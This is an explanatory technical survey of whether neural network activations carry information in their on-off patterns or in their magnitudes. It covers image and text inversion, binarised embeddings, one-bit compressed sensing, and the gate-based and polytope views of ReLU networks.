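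Removing the largest activations in fc-8 does little harm to the reconstruction, and so does removing the smallest ones in fc-6. These results are compatible, because the fc-8 test removed only five of 1,000 values, while the fc-6 test removed half of the active units. But they show that the strongest units in a layer don't always carry the most information about the image. The fc-8 result also doesn't favour on-off patterns, because the 995 remaining scores kept their exact values and the information could lie in small differences between them.

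### What a low reconstruction error means

Dosovitskiy and Brox found virtually all of fc-6's image information in its on-off pattern by comparing reconstructions from intact and binarised activations, both of which were blurry. If magnitudes carry detail that the decoder cannot extract from the intact vector, binarising them does not visibly worsen the reconstruction.

Squared error also depends more on some kinds of information than others. It is a sum over pixels, so getting the shade of a large blue sky right lowers it a great deal. The shape of a bird's beak hardly affects it because the beak covers few pixels, even though that shape may identify the species. The decoders were best at recovering the colours and rough positions of large objects, which affect squared error most.

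How two reconstruction methods compare can depend on the error measure. Mahendran and Vedaldi compared their search with an older program, HOGgle, at inverting HOG, a hand-designed description of the edge directions in each part of an image. They recomputed the HOG description of each reconstruction and measured its distance from the original's. The error was 28% for their search and 66% for HOGgle. Dosovitskiy and Brox measured pixel error instead and found no real difference between the two, with 0.63 for the search and 0.61 for HOGgle. Their own decoder, trained to minimise pixel error, had an error of 0.24.

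A decoder also learns what photographs usually look like, which helps it fill gaps. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained one to produce colour images from HOG descriptions of greyscale photographs, which contain no colour. It often coloured sky, sea, grass and trees correctly, but it left some people grey and occasionally produced a wrong colour. In another experiment they drew the value of each AlexNet unit at random from its usual range. These vectors did not come from photographs, yet the decoders for the fully connected layers turned them into somewhat realistic images. Doubling the vectors raised the contrast and changed nothing else, so a vector's magnitude mainly affected contrast.

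The decoder can use what it learned in training to fill in plausible detail that the binarised vector no longer specifies, which can hide some of the information loss. But it has to get the layout of a particular photograph from the activations, so its training alone cannot explain why that layout survives binarisation.

Even a true recovery of colour and position is not in itself evidence of semantic content, because the input pixels already contain both and a layer may simply pass them on. The apple experiment gives some reason to think AlexNet uses colour, since Dosovitskiy and Brox found that colour can matter a great deal to its predictions, but the reconstructions alone could not have shown this. An untrained network offers a way to check whether the recovery depends on learning, and later work on max pooling includes one.

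### Reconstruction from positions alone

Many image classifiers use max pooling, which keeps only the largest response in each small window of, say, four neighbouring responses. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, recorded which position in each window held the maximum. They used these records, which they called switches, to run a classifier backwards from a chosen unit to an image of what had activated it.

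In *Tunnel Effect in CNNs*, De La Roche Saint Andre, Rieger and colleagues tested how much of an image the switches contain by themselves. Their encoder had three stages of convolution and pooling. The decoder received the switches from each stage, with a layer of constants in place of the activation values. It still produced good reconstructions of ImageNet photographs. With the most filters, the typical pixel error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the switches took up 14 bits per colour value, compared with 8 in the original image. With the fewest bits, 1.75 per value, the best error was 0.139. The edges remained clear, but the colours turned dull.

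Six of the encoders came in two versions, one with random weights and one trained to classify images. In five of the six pairs, the random encoder gave the better reconstruction. Reconstruction quality therefore seems to be a poor measure of semantic content, which training a network to recognise objects should increase. De La Roche Saint Andre and colleagues suggested that training made the reconstructions worse because classification relies less on backgrounds and exact positions.

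Switches record which of four responses is largest, so they differ from on-off patterns in retaining some information about relative magnitude. In the closest later work on on-off patterns, *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) built a classifier without max pooling. They produced the same kind of visualisation by running it backwards, using the on-off patterns of its ReLU layers in place of the switches. Both methods take extra information from the original image on the way back, so the resulting picture might show that image more than it shows the chosen unit.

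Mahendran and Vedaldi tested this directly in *Salient deconvolutional networks*. They ran an image through AlexNet and stored the network's switches and on-off patterns. They then ran the network backwards three times, starting from the most active unit, from another unit chosen at random, and from a random mixture of all the units in the layer. The resulting pictures barely differed, particularly when the backward pass started from a deep layer. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) similarly concluded from mathematical analysis that, with max pooling, Zeiler and Fergus's method does little more than recover the input image.

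Mahendran and Vedaldi trained decoders of Dosovitskiy and Brox's type on the network's output together with switches (the positions of the maxima in max-pooling), on-off patterns or both, to measure how much each contributes. The error was 36% lower with switches alone than with on-off patterns alone. Adding on-off patterns to the switches lowered it by a further 15%.

Mahendran and Vedaldi compared the stored information to phase in a Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which fixes where its peaks fall. Replacing all the amplitudes with random values while keeping the phases leaves the edges of the original image recognisable. Similarly, switches and on-off patterns record where filters responded but not how strongly.

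Mahendran and Vedaldi found that visualisations using the on-off patterns highlighted the main object in a photograph, a result closer to semantic content than colour or layout. Zeiler and Fergus's method, which uses only the switches, highlighted the scene almost evenly. Mahendran and Vedaldi then turned the visualisations into outlines for 4,276 images with hand-marked objects and measured the overlap with the marked regions. With AlexNet, the two methods that used on-off patterns scored 57.1% and 55.6%. The switch-only method scored 48.3%, little better than the 46.3% for a fixed blob in the middle of the picture. On-off patterns therefore help to separate objects from background. However, selecting a different class unit left the visualisation almost unchanged, so the user could not choose which object it highlighted.

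None of this work repeats the binarisation test. Mahendran and Vedaldi stored the patterns of every ReLU layer during the forward pass, including early ones that record the image in fine spatial detail. Dosovitskiy and Brox used only the pattern of one layer at a time, and in fc-6 that pattern has no spatial arrangement.

### Recovering text from language models

Text is made of discrete tokens, so an inversion can recover it exactly, and checking the result doesn't require choosing a similarity measure. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that two different prompts almost never lead to the same hidden state in a standard transformer. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their final hidden states is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights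 with measure zero. The paper rules out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different hidden states. Randomly initialised weights therefore fall outside this set with probability one, and gradient descent does not move them into it.

The inversion algorithm needs the model's weights and the hidden states of all the tokens at one layer. Because each state depends only on its own token and earlier ones, the algorithm can work from left to right. It tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the recorded state, keeps that token, and moves on to the second. It uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average. Trying candidates in random order took over an hour.

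*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also uses gradients to recover text, starting from last-layer states. By the theorem, each set of states belongs to exactly one text, so the only difficulty is finding it efficiently. For AlexNet's deep layers, by contrast, Mahendran and Vedaldi found several images that matched the same activations about equally well.

The proof also shows that exact recovery is weak evidence about meaning, because it covers models with random weights, before any training. An untrained transformer that has learned nothing about language still keeps every prompt distinct, much as the random image encoders preserved the photographs. Nikolaou and colleagues regard the result as a sound basis for probing, because missing information cannot explain a probe's failure. That is right, but it also means that the information is present without training. Training can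 change whether a later layer is able to use it.

Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, partly recovered users' text from hidden states that were almost useless to the model itself. They trained a translation model to turn hidden states from Llama-3-8B's middle layer back into prompts about mental health, then tested whether damaging the states, for example by dropout, would protect the user's privacy. When 70% or more of the coordinates were set to zero, Llama's score on a multiple-choice exam fell close to the 25% expected from guessing, but the recovered text still scored above 70 out of 100 for similarity to the original prompt.

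How much of the text they revealed is less clear, because the similarity score can be high even when many tokens are wrong. In another of Dong and colleagues' experiments on mental-health prompts, an attack with a similarity score of 72 matched the original tokens with an F1 score of 43 out of 100, and one with a similarity score of 53 had an F1 of 15. A similarity score just above 70 therefore probably means that the attack recovered the gist but not the wording.

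Neither study repeats the binarisation test on hidden states by reducing each coordinate to its sign. Both quantise the model's weights, storing them with fewer bits, but this is far less drastic and leaves the hidden states with many possible values. Nikolaou and colleagues recovered every token from two models with 4-bit weights, and Dong and colleagues found that 4-bit weights made almost no difference to their attack.

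The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues does not cover hidden states reduced to their signs. Its guarantee for noisy states holds only if the noise is smaller than half the distance between the two closest candidates, and they say quantisation can make different prompts collide. The signs have enough capacity to identify a token. Llama-3.1-8B chooses among about 128,000 tokens, so identifying one takes 17 bits, and the signs of its 4,096 hidden-state coordinates can hold up to 4,096 bits. But two tokens with slightly different hidden states can have the same sign in every coordinate, and in the model's first layer Nikolaou and colleagues found prompts whose states were only 0.001 apart.

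## Why a binary code keeps much of a vector's direction

Binarising the activations of AlexNet's fully connected layers hardly changed its classification scores or the images that decoders reconstructed from those layers. A binarised vector usually points in nearly the same direction as the original, so a network that stored all its content in directions could produce the same results. These results alone therefore don't establish that the layers store content in the on-off pattern rather than in the direction of the activation vector.

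### The angle between a vector and its binary code

Let x be an activation vector with k non-zero entries. Its binarised version b has a 1 for every positive entry, a −1 for every negative entry and a 0 everywhere else. For ReLU activations, b is the on-off pattern. The cosine of the angle θ between x and b is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. Each term in the dot product is an entry of x times its own sign, which is the entry's absolute value. The length of b is √k, because it has k entries of size 1. This gives:

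cos θ = (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|) / (√k · ‖x‖)

For (4, 3, 0, 0, 1), the absolute values add up to 8, k is 3 and the length is √26, or 5.10. The cosine is 8 / (1.73 × 5.10) = 0.906, so binarisation turns the vector by 25 degrees.

Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by k gives the mean size of the non-zero entries divided by their root mean square. If all these entries have the same size, the two are equal and the angle is zero. The tangent of the angle equals the standard deviation of the sizes divided by their mean, so the angle grows as the sizes become more unequal. The number of entries affects the angle only if it changes this ratio, so binarisation need not turn a vector with thousands of entries further than one with five.

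If the entries follow a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, their mean absolute value is √(2/π) times their root mean square, so the cosine is 0.798 and the angle 37 degrees. The same holds for ReLU activations whose weighted sums follow this distribution, because the values of the active units follow its positive half. An exponential distribution has more very small and very large values. Its root mean square is √2 times its mean, so the cosine is 0.707 and the angle 45 degrees.

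*The High-Dimensional Geometry of Binary Neural Networks* (Anderson and Berg, 2017) derives the 37-degree result for vectors that are equally likely to point in any direction. It also shows that the variance of the angle's cosine shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of dimensions. In a layer of thousands of units, almost every such vector is therefore very close to 37 degrees from its binary code.

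An angle of 37 degrees is small in a space of many dimensions. The cosine between two random vectors has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√n. With 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation is 1/64, so nearly all random pairs are between 87 and 93 degrees apart. An angle of 37 degrees has a cosine of 0.8, which is about 51 standard deviations above the mean for random pairs.

### The effect on a linear readout

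A linear classifier computes the dot product of the activations with a weight vector w. To see how binarisation affects it, scale x and b to length 1 and write them as x̂ and b̂. In the Gaussian case, b̂ is the sum of a part along x̂ and a part at right angles to it:

b̂ = 0.8 x̂ + 0.6 e

Here e is a vector of length 1 perpendicular to x̂. The classifier's output becomes 0.8 (w·x̂) + 0.6 (w·e). The first term is the original output reduced by a fifth for every class. The second term is an error. If w also has length 1 and is unrelated to e, the error is typically about 0.6/64, or 0.009, in a layer of 4,096 units. An output of 0.20 would become about 0.16, give or take 0.01.

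Anderson and Berg checked this on a network that used only +1 and −1 for its weights and activations and was trained to classify CIFAR-10 photographs. The training method also keeps a real-valued copy of each weight to accumulate small updates, so they could compare the two versions. In the higher layers, the angles between the binary and real-valued weight vectors were close to 37 degrees, though slightly larger than the theory predicts. In every layer except the first, the activations' dot products with the binary weights were strongly correlated with their dot products with the real-valued weights. Binarising the activations also preserved the dot products well.

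The agreement was better than the angles alone would produce. When Anderson and Berg randomly permuted the activations, which removes the correlations between units, the agreement in the higher layers fell substantially. The weights had thus kept their values best along the directions in which the activations vary most. This network is weaker evidence about AlexNet because it was trained with binary weights and activations from the start, and AlexNet was not.

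### Binarisation compared with dropping units

The angle may also explain why random dropout harmed Dosovitskiy and Brox's reconstructions more than binarisation did. If dropout removes a random half of the active units, the remaining vector has about half the squared length, so its cosine with the original is about √0.5 and the angle between them is about 45 degrees. The table gives rough calculations of this angle for all their operations, not measurements from AlexNet. The calculations assume that the sizes of the active units follow either the positive half of a Gaussian or an exponential distribution.

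| Operation | Angle, half-Gaussian sizes | Angle, exponential sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Binarise | 37° | 45° |
| Drop a random half | 45° | 45° |
| Drop a random half, then binarise | 56° | 60° |
| Drop the weakest half, then binarise | 26° | 32° |

Dropping a random half and then binarising turns the vector the most, and it substantially harmed the reconstructions. Dropping the weakest half before binarising turns the vector less than binarising alone does, and in most layers it gave better images. These results are roughly what one would expect if the decoder depended on direction.

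Harmless binarisation is therefore not evidence against the view that features are directions. An experiment to distinguish the two explanations would have to rotate the vector much further than binarisation does, without changing its pattern. For example, (10, 1, 0) and (1, 10, 0) have the same pattern but are 79 degrees apart. A network that used only the pattern would produce the same output for both, but one that used direction would produce different outputs.

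### Directions from random signs

Two older mathematical results show more generally that signs can preserve direction. One concerns random projections. If two vectors x and y are separated by an angle θ and a is a random vector, then a·x and a·y have different signs only if the plane perpendicular to a passes between x and y.

Only the part of a that lies in the plane containing x and y affects either dot product, and this part is equally likely to point in any direction within the plane. The two dot products have different signs when it points into either of two arcs of the circle of directions, each of size θ. The probability that the signs differ is therefore 2θ/(2π), or θ/π.

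Two vectors 60 degrees apart get different signs in a third of random projections. Over many projections, the share of differing signs gives an estimate of the angle that doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths. With 1,000 projections, the estimate for these two vectors would have a standard error of about 2.7 degrees.

The other result goes further and recovers the vector itself. Compressed sensing reconstructs a sparse vector, which has few non-zero entries, from a relatively small number of weighted sums of its entries. In the one-bit version, which Boufounos and Baraniuk introduced, only the sign of each sum is available:

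y = sign(Ax)

Each row of the matrix A contains the weights for one sum. *One-bit compressed sensing by linear programming* (2011) proves that a computer can use the signs of these sums to efficiently and accurately recover the direction of a vector with s non-zero entries out of n. With random weights, the number of signs needed grows in proportion to s log²(n/s), so it increases almost linearly with s but only slowly with n.

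The vector's length cannot be recovered from the signs alone because, as *One-Bit Compressed Sensing by Greedy Algorithms* (2013) points out, multiplying x by any positive number leaves every sign unchanged. *One-bit compressive sensing with norm estimation* (2014) shows that adding a known, non-zero constant to each sum before taking the sign makes it possible to estimate the length, provided a bound on the length is known in advance. For example, if the constant is −5, a weighted sum of 3 gives a negative sign, but doubling the vector raises the sum to 6 and makes the sign positive.

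Many researchers believe that activation vectors are sums of a few directions from a set larger than the number of units. Such a vector need not have many zero entries, so the basic theorem does not cover it. *One-Bit Compressive Sensing of Dictionary-Sparse Signals* (2016) shows that the signs of random projections are also enough to estimate the direction of these vectors, and that random thresholds make it possible to estimate their length as well.

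The on-off pattern of a ReLU layer is a similar set of one-bit measurements of the layer before it. Each unit computes a weighted sum and adds a constant, and the pattern records whether the result is positive. With random weights, the pattern would contain a good deal of information about the direction of the previous layer's activation vector, and the constants could add some information about its length. Training makes the weights far from random, so these theorems do not guarantee the same for AlexNet, but they make it less surprising that one of its on-off patterns contains so much information.

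### Capacity and density

A binary code has ample room for a class label. If every unit is on with probability p, independently of the others, it holds this many bits:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Agrawal and colleagues measured a density of 16.1% in fc-6. At that density, a binary code can carry at most 0.64 bits per unit, or about 2,600 bits for the layer. Picking one of 1,000 classes takes about 10 bits. The layer's true capacity is below 2,600 bits because some units are on more often than others and units that respond to related things tend to be on together, but it would have to be about 260 times lower to be too small for the label. Sufficient capacity does not ensure that the code contains the label or that a linear classifier can read it.

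The share of active units also affects how far apart the codes for different images are. Suppose two images are unrelated and their codes have n units, each on independently with probability p. About np² units are on in both, and each code has a length of about √(np), so the cosine between the codes is:

np² / (√(np) · √(np)) = p

Two unrelated binary codes have a cosine similarity of 0.16 in fc-6, which puts them 81 degrees apart. In conv-1, where 87.5% of activations are non-zero, the similarity is 0.875 and the angle is only 29 degrees. If the non-zero activations had half-Gaussian magnitudes, the unbinarised vectors would be about 84 degrees apart in fc-6 and 56 degrees apart in conv-1. Binarisation would then hardly change the angle in fc-6 but would roughly halve it in conv-1.

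This may be one reason binarisation did so much more harm in conv-1, but the calculation is rough and no experiment has confirmed it. A linear classifier can subtract the part that all codes share, so a high cosine between codes does not in itself prevent it from separating them. The information in single units matters more here. Under the same assumptions, whether a unit is on accounts for about 60% of the variance of its activation in fc-6 but only 18% in conv-1.

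Density does not explain the differences among the other convolutional layers. Conv-5 has a smaller share of active units than conv-2, but binarisation lowered conv-5's score more.

### Where the argument fails

Most of the reasoning above assumes that units are largely independent. If, at the extreme, 4,096 units were copies of only ten signals, their pattern would hold at most ten bits. A linear readout would also have a larger error, because copies of the same signal would have identical errors, which would add up instead of cancelling.

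Anderson and Berg found a milder case in the first layer of their network, where the dot products agreed least. Its input is a patch of 3 by 3 pixels with three colour values each, or 27 numbers. Neighbouring pixels are so similar that three directions account for 90% of the variation between patches. The two most important of these are uniform colours. In a bright patch with a faint edge, all 27 numbers can be above average, so they all get the same sign and the binary code loses the edge. Replacing the binary weights of all convolutional layers with the real-valued ones changed classification performance by only 3%, and the first layer accounted for all of that change.

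They suggested rotating such data before binarising it and then rotating it back:

Rᵀ sign(Rx)

The rotation R mixes the original coordinates, so a faint edge can change some of the signs even in a bright patch. The signs of the rotated coordinates can therefore preserve direction better than the signs of the units themselves.

The argument also fails when a few coordinates are very large. If 4,095 coordinates have size 1 and one has size 200, the cosine between the vector and its signs is only 0.32, or 71 degrees, because the signs give the largest coordinate no more weight than any other. Losing that coordinate's size may be harmless if it is nearly the same for every input, since it then carries little information about the input. The 37-degree result alone is therefore not enough to predict what happens when language models' hidden states are reduced to their signs.

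### One-bit text embeddings

Text search is a practical test of how well signs preserve a vector's direction. An embedding model turns each document and query into a vector, and the search engine returns the documents whose vectors have the highest cosine with the query's. Keeping only the sign of each coordinate cuts storage from 32 bits per coordinate to one. The engine then compares codes by their Hamming distance, the number of coordinates in which they differ. If two codes of d bits differ in h places, the cosine between the corresponding vectors of +1s and −1s is 1 − 2h/d, so ranking by Hamming distance is the same as ranking by the cosine between these binarised vectors.

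*HAKARI-Bench* (Tateno, 2026) tested this with 33 embedding models on 551 search tasks in 43 languages. It measured performance with nDCG@10, which runs here from 0 to 100 and is high when the relevant documents are near the top of the first ten results. Keeping only signs lowered the score by 6.5 points on average. Reranking the binary codes' top 100 documents with the original vectors reduced the average loss to 0.93 points.

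The table gives the scores for some of the models, with each of 35 groups of tasks weighted equally.

| Model | Original vectors | Signs only | Signs, then top 100 ranked again |
|---|---|---|---|
| jina-v5-small | 64.93 | 62.92 | 64.85 |
| Qwen3-Embed-0.6B | 61.77 | 58.84 | 61.68 |
| bge-m3 | 59.77 | 55.37 | 59.62 |
| mE5-large | 58.18 | 40.27 | 54.67 |
| mE5-small | 53.60 | 17.82 | 38.75 |

For the first three models, the signs were nearly always enough to find the right documents but not to put them in the best order. The random-projection result predicts this. If the signs of 1,024 coordinates behaved like those of 1,024 random projections, an estimate of a 40-degree angle from them would have a standard error of about 2.3 degrees. This is precise enough to separate related documents from unrelated ones but not to rank two documents that are almost equally close to the query. However,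 Tateno's collections contained at most about 10,000 documents, and relevant documents might fall outside the top 100 more often in a larger collection.

*Balancing hierarchical representation and quantization* (2026) illustrates how binary codes can lose ranking order, using a query and a relevant document that have the same code. Their Hamming distance is zero, but so is the distance from the query to any other document with that code, so Hamming distance cannot rank these documents. An index of one million vectors shrinks from 4.10 to 0.02 gigabytes, although part of this reduction comes from keeping only 128 of the 1,024 coordinates.

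*Dimension vs. Precision* (2025) reports a much worse outcome for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small embedding model with 384 coordinates. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims to match with research abstracts, the paper calls the effect of binarisation "catastrophic" and attributes it to the loss of magnitudes. Tateno found that the same model lost only 4.4 points on average across many kinds of search. The SciFact result is therefore not typical of this model, and may be specific to that dataset or to how the experiment compared the codes.

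Models with the same number of coordinates differed greatly in Tateno's test. Among those with 384, mE5-small lost 35.8 points, eight times as many as all-MiniLM-L6-v2. Among those with 1,024, mE5-large lost 17.9 and jina-v5-small 2.0. With its signs alone, mE5-small did far worse than BM25, a standard keyword-matching method, which scored 50.24. Tateno concluded that robustness to binarisation depends on how a model was trained, not on its size or number of coordinates. Training could have this effect, for example, by giving all of a model's vectors a large component in common. Many coordinates would then have the same sign for every text, and their bits would be as uninformative as those of ReLU units that are always on.

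## How the on-off pattern selects the function a network computes

In a ReLU network, the on-off pattern describes the input and also determines which function the network applies to it. The network computes the same affine function, a weighted sum of the input's numbers plus a constant, for all inputs that switch on the same units in every layer. Inputs with a different pattern generally get different weights and a different constant.

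### One pattern, one affine function

A ReLU unit in effect multiplies its weighted sum by 1 if the sum is positive and by 0 otherwise. Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, used this property to write a whole network as a product of matrices. Each layer gets a diagonal matrix D, with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. With two hidden layers, weight matrices W₁, W₂ and W₃, and constants (biases) b₁, b₂ and b₃, the network computes:

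a₁ = D₁(W₁x + b₁)

a₂ = D₂(W₂a₁ + b₂)

y = W₃a₂ + b₃

Substituting each line into the next gives:

y = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁x + (W₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + W₃D₂b₂ + b₃)

Fixing the on-off pattern fixes D₁ and D₂. Everything on the right except x is then constant, so y is an affine function of x.

A network with two inputs, two ReLU units and one output is small enough to work through by hand:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

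y = 2h₁ − h₂

It has four on-off patterns, each with its own formula.

| Units on | Inputs with this pattern | Output y |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ and h₂ | x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ > 1 | x₁ − 3x₂ + 1 |
| h₁ only | x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | 2x₁ − 2x₂ |
| h₂ only | x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ > 1 | 1 − x₁ − x₂ |
| Neither | x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | 0 |

The input (2, 1) switches on both units and gives y = 0. The input (1, 2) switches on only h₂ and gives y = −2.

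The inputs that share a pattern form a linear region. Here the lines x₁ = x₂ and x₁ + x₂ = 1 cut the plane into four regions. In a deeper network, the boundaries from later layers bend where they cross boundaries from earlier layers, but every region is still a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents.

The pattern selects the formula, but the output also depends on the values. For example, the inputs (2, 1) and (3, 1) each switch on both units, but their outputs are 0 and 1.

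The length of the input can also affect the pattern. Shrinking (2, 1) to a fifth of its length gives (0.4, 0.2), which points in the same direction. The sum x₁ + x₂ is now 0.6, which becomes negative after adding h₂'s bias of −1, so h₂ switches off and the output becomes 0.4. Without biases, rescaling the input would change no signs, so the pattern would depend only on the input's direction.

With biases, the length of an input can change the sign of the output while the pattern stays the same. The inputs (1, 0.5) and (4, 2) have the same direction and switch on both units, so the network computes x₁ − 3x₂ + 1 for each, but the outputs are 0.5 and −1. If a positive output meant "cat" and a negative one "dog", the two inputs would get different labels. The sign changes because the constant 1 does not grow with the input, so it matters less as the input gets longer.

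### Separating the gates from the weights

Training changes a network's weights and therefore which units each input switches on. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, asked which change matters more. They call the 0 or 1 that multiplies a unit's weighted sum the unit's gate, and write the output as a sum over paths. A path starts at one input number, passes through one unit in each layer and ends at the output. It contributes the input number multiplied by all the weights and gates along the way, so a single gate of 0 removes its contribution. In the two-unit network, the input (1, 2) has active paths only through h₂. They contribute −1 and −2, and the bias adds 1, so the output is −2.

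Lakshminarayanan and Singh separated gates from weights by using two networks with the same architecture, a gating network and a weight network. The gating network is an ordinary ReLU network that supplies only its on-off pattern. Each unit in the weight network computes its own weighted sum and multiplies it by the gate of the corresponding unit in the gating network. They froze the gating network, which was either untrained with random weights or a copy of a trained network, and trained the weight network from scratch.

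| Network and dataset | Random gates | Gates from a trained network | Ordinary ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 96.02% | 97.82% | 98.14% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 64.86% | 71.40% | 72.43% |
| Convolutional with average pooling, CIFAR-10 | 67.09% | 79.68% | 80.32% |

In the network with average pooling, trained gates raised accuracy by 12.6 points, almost to the level of the ordinary network. Gates copied after ten passes through the training data gave 72%, and those copied after 60 passes gave 79.43%, so the useful patterns formed gradually. Lakshminarayanan and Singh concluded that a ReLU network stores almost everything it learns in its gates. The figures in the table are for Adam, a common training algorithm. The evidence was weaker when the convolutional network without pooling was trained with plain stochastic gradient descent. Trained gates then gave 63.06%,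 about halfway between the 58.92% for random gates and the 67.02% for the ordinary network.

Random gates also did well on CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%. According to Lakshminarayanan and Singh, Fiat, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz had tested the opposite hypothesis in 2019, that ReLU networks succeed mainly because of their trained weights. In networks with one hidden layer, on MNIST and a similar dataset of clothing images, ordinary ReLU networks were only slightly better than networks with random gates. These findings are compatible because the signs of random weighted sums preserve a good deal of an input's direction, so even random gates carry information that the trained weights can use. Training the gates then adds little on an easy dataset and more on a harder one.

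The weight network in these experiments still received the image. Lakshminarayanan, Singh and Rajkumar (2022), in *Explicitising the Implicit Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks via Duality*, replaced that input with a constant 1, so the image could affect the output only through the gates. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 93.4% with VGG-16 and 93.9% with ResNet-110, compared with 93.6% and 94.0% for the ordinary networks.

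The on-off patterns of all layers together therefore contain nearly all the information these networks need to name the object. This is compatible with the collapse of Wu and colleagues' fully binarised CIFAR-10 network, because that network computed its patterns from binarised activations, while the gating network computes them from intact magnitudes. Magnitudes may thus be necessary for producing the right patterns even if the weight network does not need them. The result is also only weak evidence about any single layer, because the patterns of the early layers record much of the image's detail.

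Lakshminarayanan and colleagues then applied the gates to the wrong layers, for example using the first layer's pattern in the third, and trained the weights for that order. In a network with four convolutional layers, accuracy averaged 79.5% over the 23 possible reorderings and was 79.0% with the layers in their original order. Their explanation starts from a theorem about very wide networks with fixed gates. Training the weights of such a network is equivalent to comparing inputs by a measure of similarity, which for fully connected layers is proportional to:

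(x · x′) × s₁ × s₂ × … × sₗ

Here x and x′ are two inputs, and s₁ to sₗ count the units that are on for both inputs in each of the l hidden layers. Their product is the number of paths from each input coordinate that are active for both inputs. If two inputs share three active units in one layer and four in the other, they share 12 such paths, whichever layer comes first. Replacing the image with a constant makes x · x′ the same for every pair of inputs but leaves the shared paths unchanged.

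Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2021), in *Disentangling deep neural networks with rectified linear units using duality*, also removed the ReLUs from the gating network, so that each gate depended on a single flat boundary in the space of images. These networks reached more than 83.5% of the accuracy of ordinary ones on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Flat boundaries seem to be enough for much of the performance, while the rest may require the bent boundaries that ReLUs produce. This test isolates the on-off pattern less well than those with frozen gates, because they trained the gating network together with the weights. That required soft gates with values between 0 and 1, which could have passed on some information about magnitude.

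### Regions instead of directions

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey et al., 2022) proposes that regions of activation space may be a better unit of meaning than directions in networks with ReLUs and similar nonlinearities. Vectors in the same region share an on-off pattern, so they undergo the same affine transformation, and vectors in neighbouring regions usually undergo a similar one. The paper suggests that a feature is a group of nearby regions that transform activations in similar ways.

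Black and colleagues were trying to solve two problems with the view that features are directions. First, when a layer represents more features than it has units, the directions overlap, and some respond to several unrelated things. Second, a direction's meaning can change with the vector's length. They multiplied the activations in a hidden layer of InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier, by a constant. This left the activations' direction unchanged but could change the label, in one case from cougar to cheetah.

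Black and colleagues identified each region by recording which units were on in a series of layers, starting at the layer of interest. They call this binary record a spline code. Because of the biases, it contains information about length as well as direction. In the two-unit network, for instance, both units can be on only if x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1, which rules out very short inputs. Black and colleagues point out that much of the information about magnitude therefore survives binarisation. Even if spline codes capture meaning, then, magnitude could still matter.

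Black and colleagues predicted that a direction with several meanings would pass through several regions with one meaning each. They grouped similar activation vectors from InceptionV1 and from GPT-2, an early language model, and found that most groups had a single theme. Some InceptionV1 groups corresponded to particular kinds of animal, and some GPT-2 groups corresponded to strings of DNA or words for particular emotions. Grouping GPT-2's spline codes also produced recognisable themes, such as decimal points, spans of time and terms for patients in medical trials.

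This is fairly weak evidence that regions, rather than directions, carry meaning. Black and colleagues identified the themes by reading examples and did not score them, and vectors that lie close together would probably share a theme under either view. They also extracted 64 directions from one layer of GPT-2 using non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates activation vectors as sums of a few directions, and these too mostly had a single meaning. They accepted that some directions keep their meaning across the regions of a layer.

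They also expected to find more boundaries between inputs with different meanings. To measure this, they counted the units that differed between two images' spline codes and divided by the distance between their activation vectors, because images of different classes tend to be further apart. In the trained InceptionV1, boundaries were slightly denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The difference was larger in layers closer to the output and absent in an untrained network, so training seems to place boundaries partly according to class.

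The scaling experiment gave a more mixed result. If boundaries determine where a direction stops being valid, the label should change when a growing or shrinking vector crosses many of them. Black and colleagues multiplied hidden activations in InceptionV1 by a range of factors and measured boundary density and class scores. The density peaked at about half the vector's original length, as it did for random directions, but an untrained network showed no such peak. As the vector grew beyond its original length, it crossed fewer boundaries, but the label still changed. Black and colleagues concluded that dense boundaries mark only the shortest length at which a direction keeps its meaning.

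They suggested that long vectors can move a great distance even when the transformation changes little. The two-unit network shows another way length can affect the output. The inputs (1, 0.5) and (4, 2) get outputs with different signs, although no boundary separates them, because the constant term matters less for the longer input. Regions therefore don't fully account for the effects of length, even in a network where they describe the computation exactly.

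### Too many regions

One objection to treating regions as units of meaning is that there are far too many of them. Sudjianto and colleagues worked through a network with two inputs and hidden layers of two and four units. Its six units could form 64 on-off patterns, of which 22 occur. For a network with d inputs and L hidden layers of k units, the number of patterns that occur can grow as fast as k^(dL), which is 10⁶⁰ for ten inputs and three layers of 100 units.

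Training examples fall into only a small fraction of these regions, but many of the regions they occupy may contain just one example. Sudjianto and colleagues describe this as a critical problem in networks with very many parameters. An observer cannot learn what the inputs in a region have in common from a single example.

They respond by merging connected regions whose formulas have similar coefficients, while Black and colleagues group similar spline codes. Both methods reduce the number of regions, but another drawback of grouping, as Black and colleagues acknowledge, is that each input belongs to only one group. A photograph of a dog on grass and one of a dog on sand may therefore need different groups, with nothing to show that both contain a dog. Directions can be added together, so one direction for "dog" could serve for both photographs.

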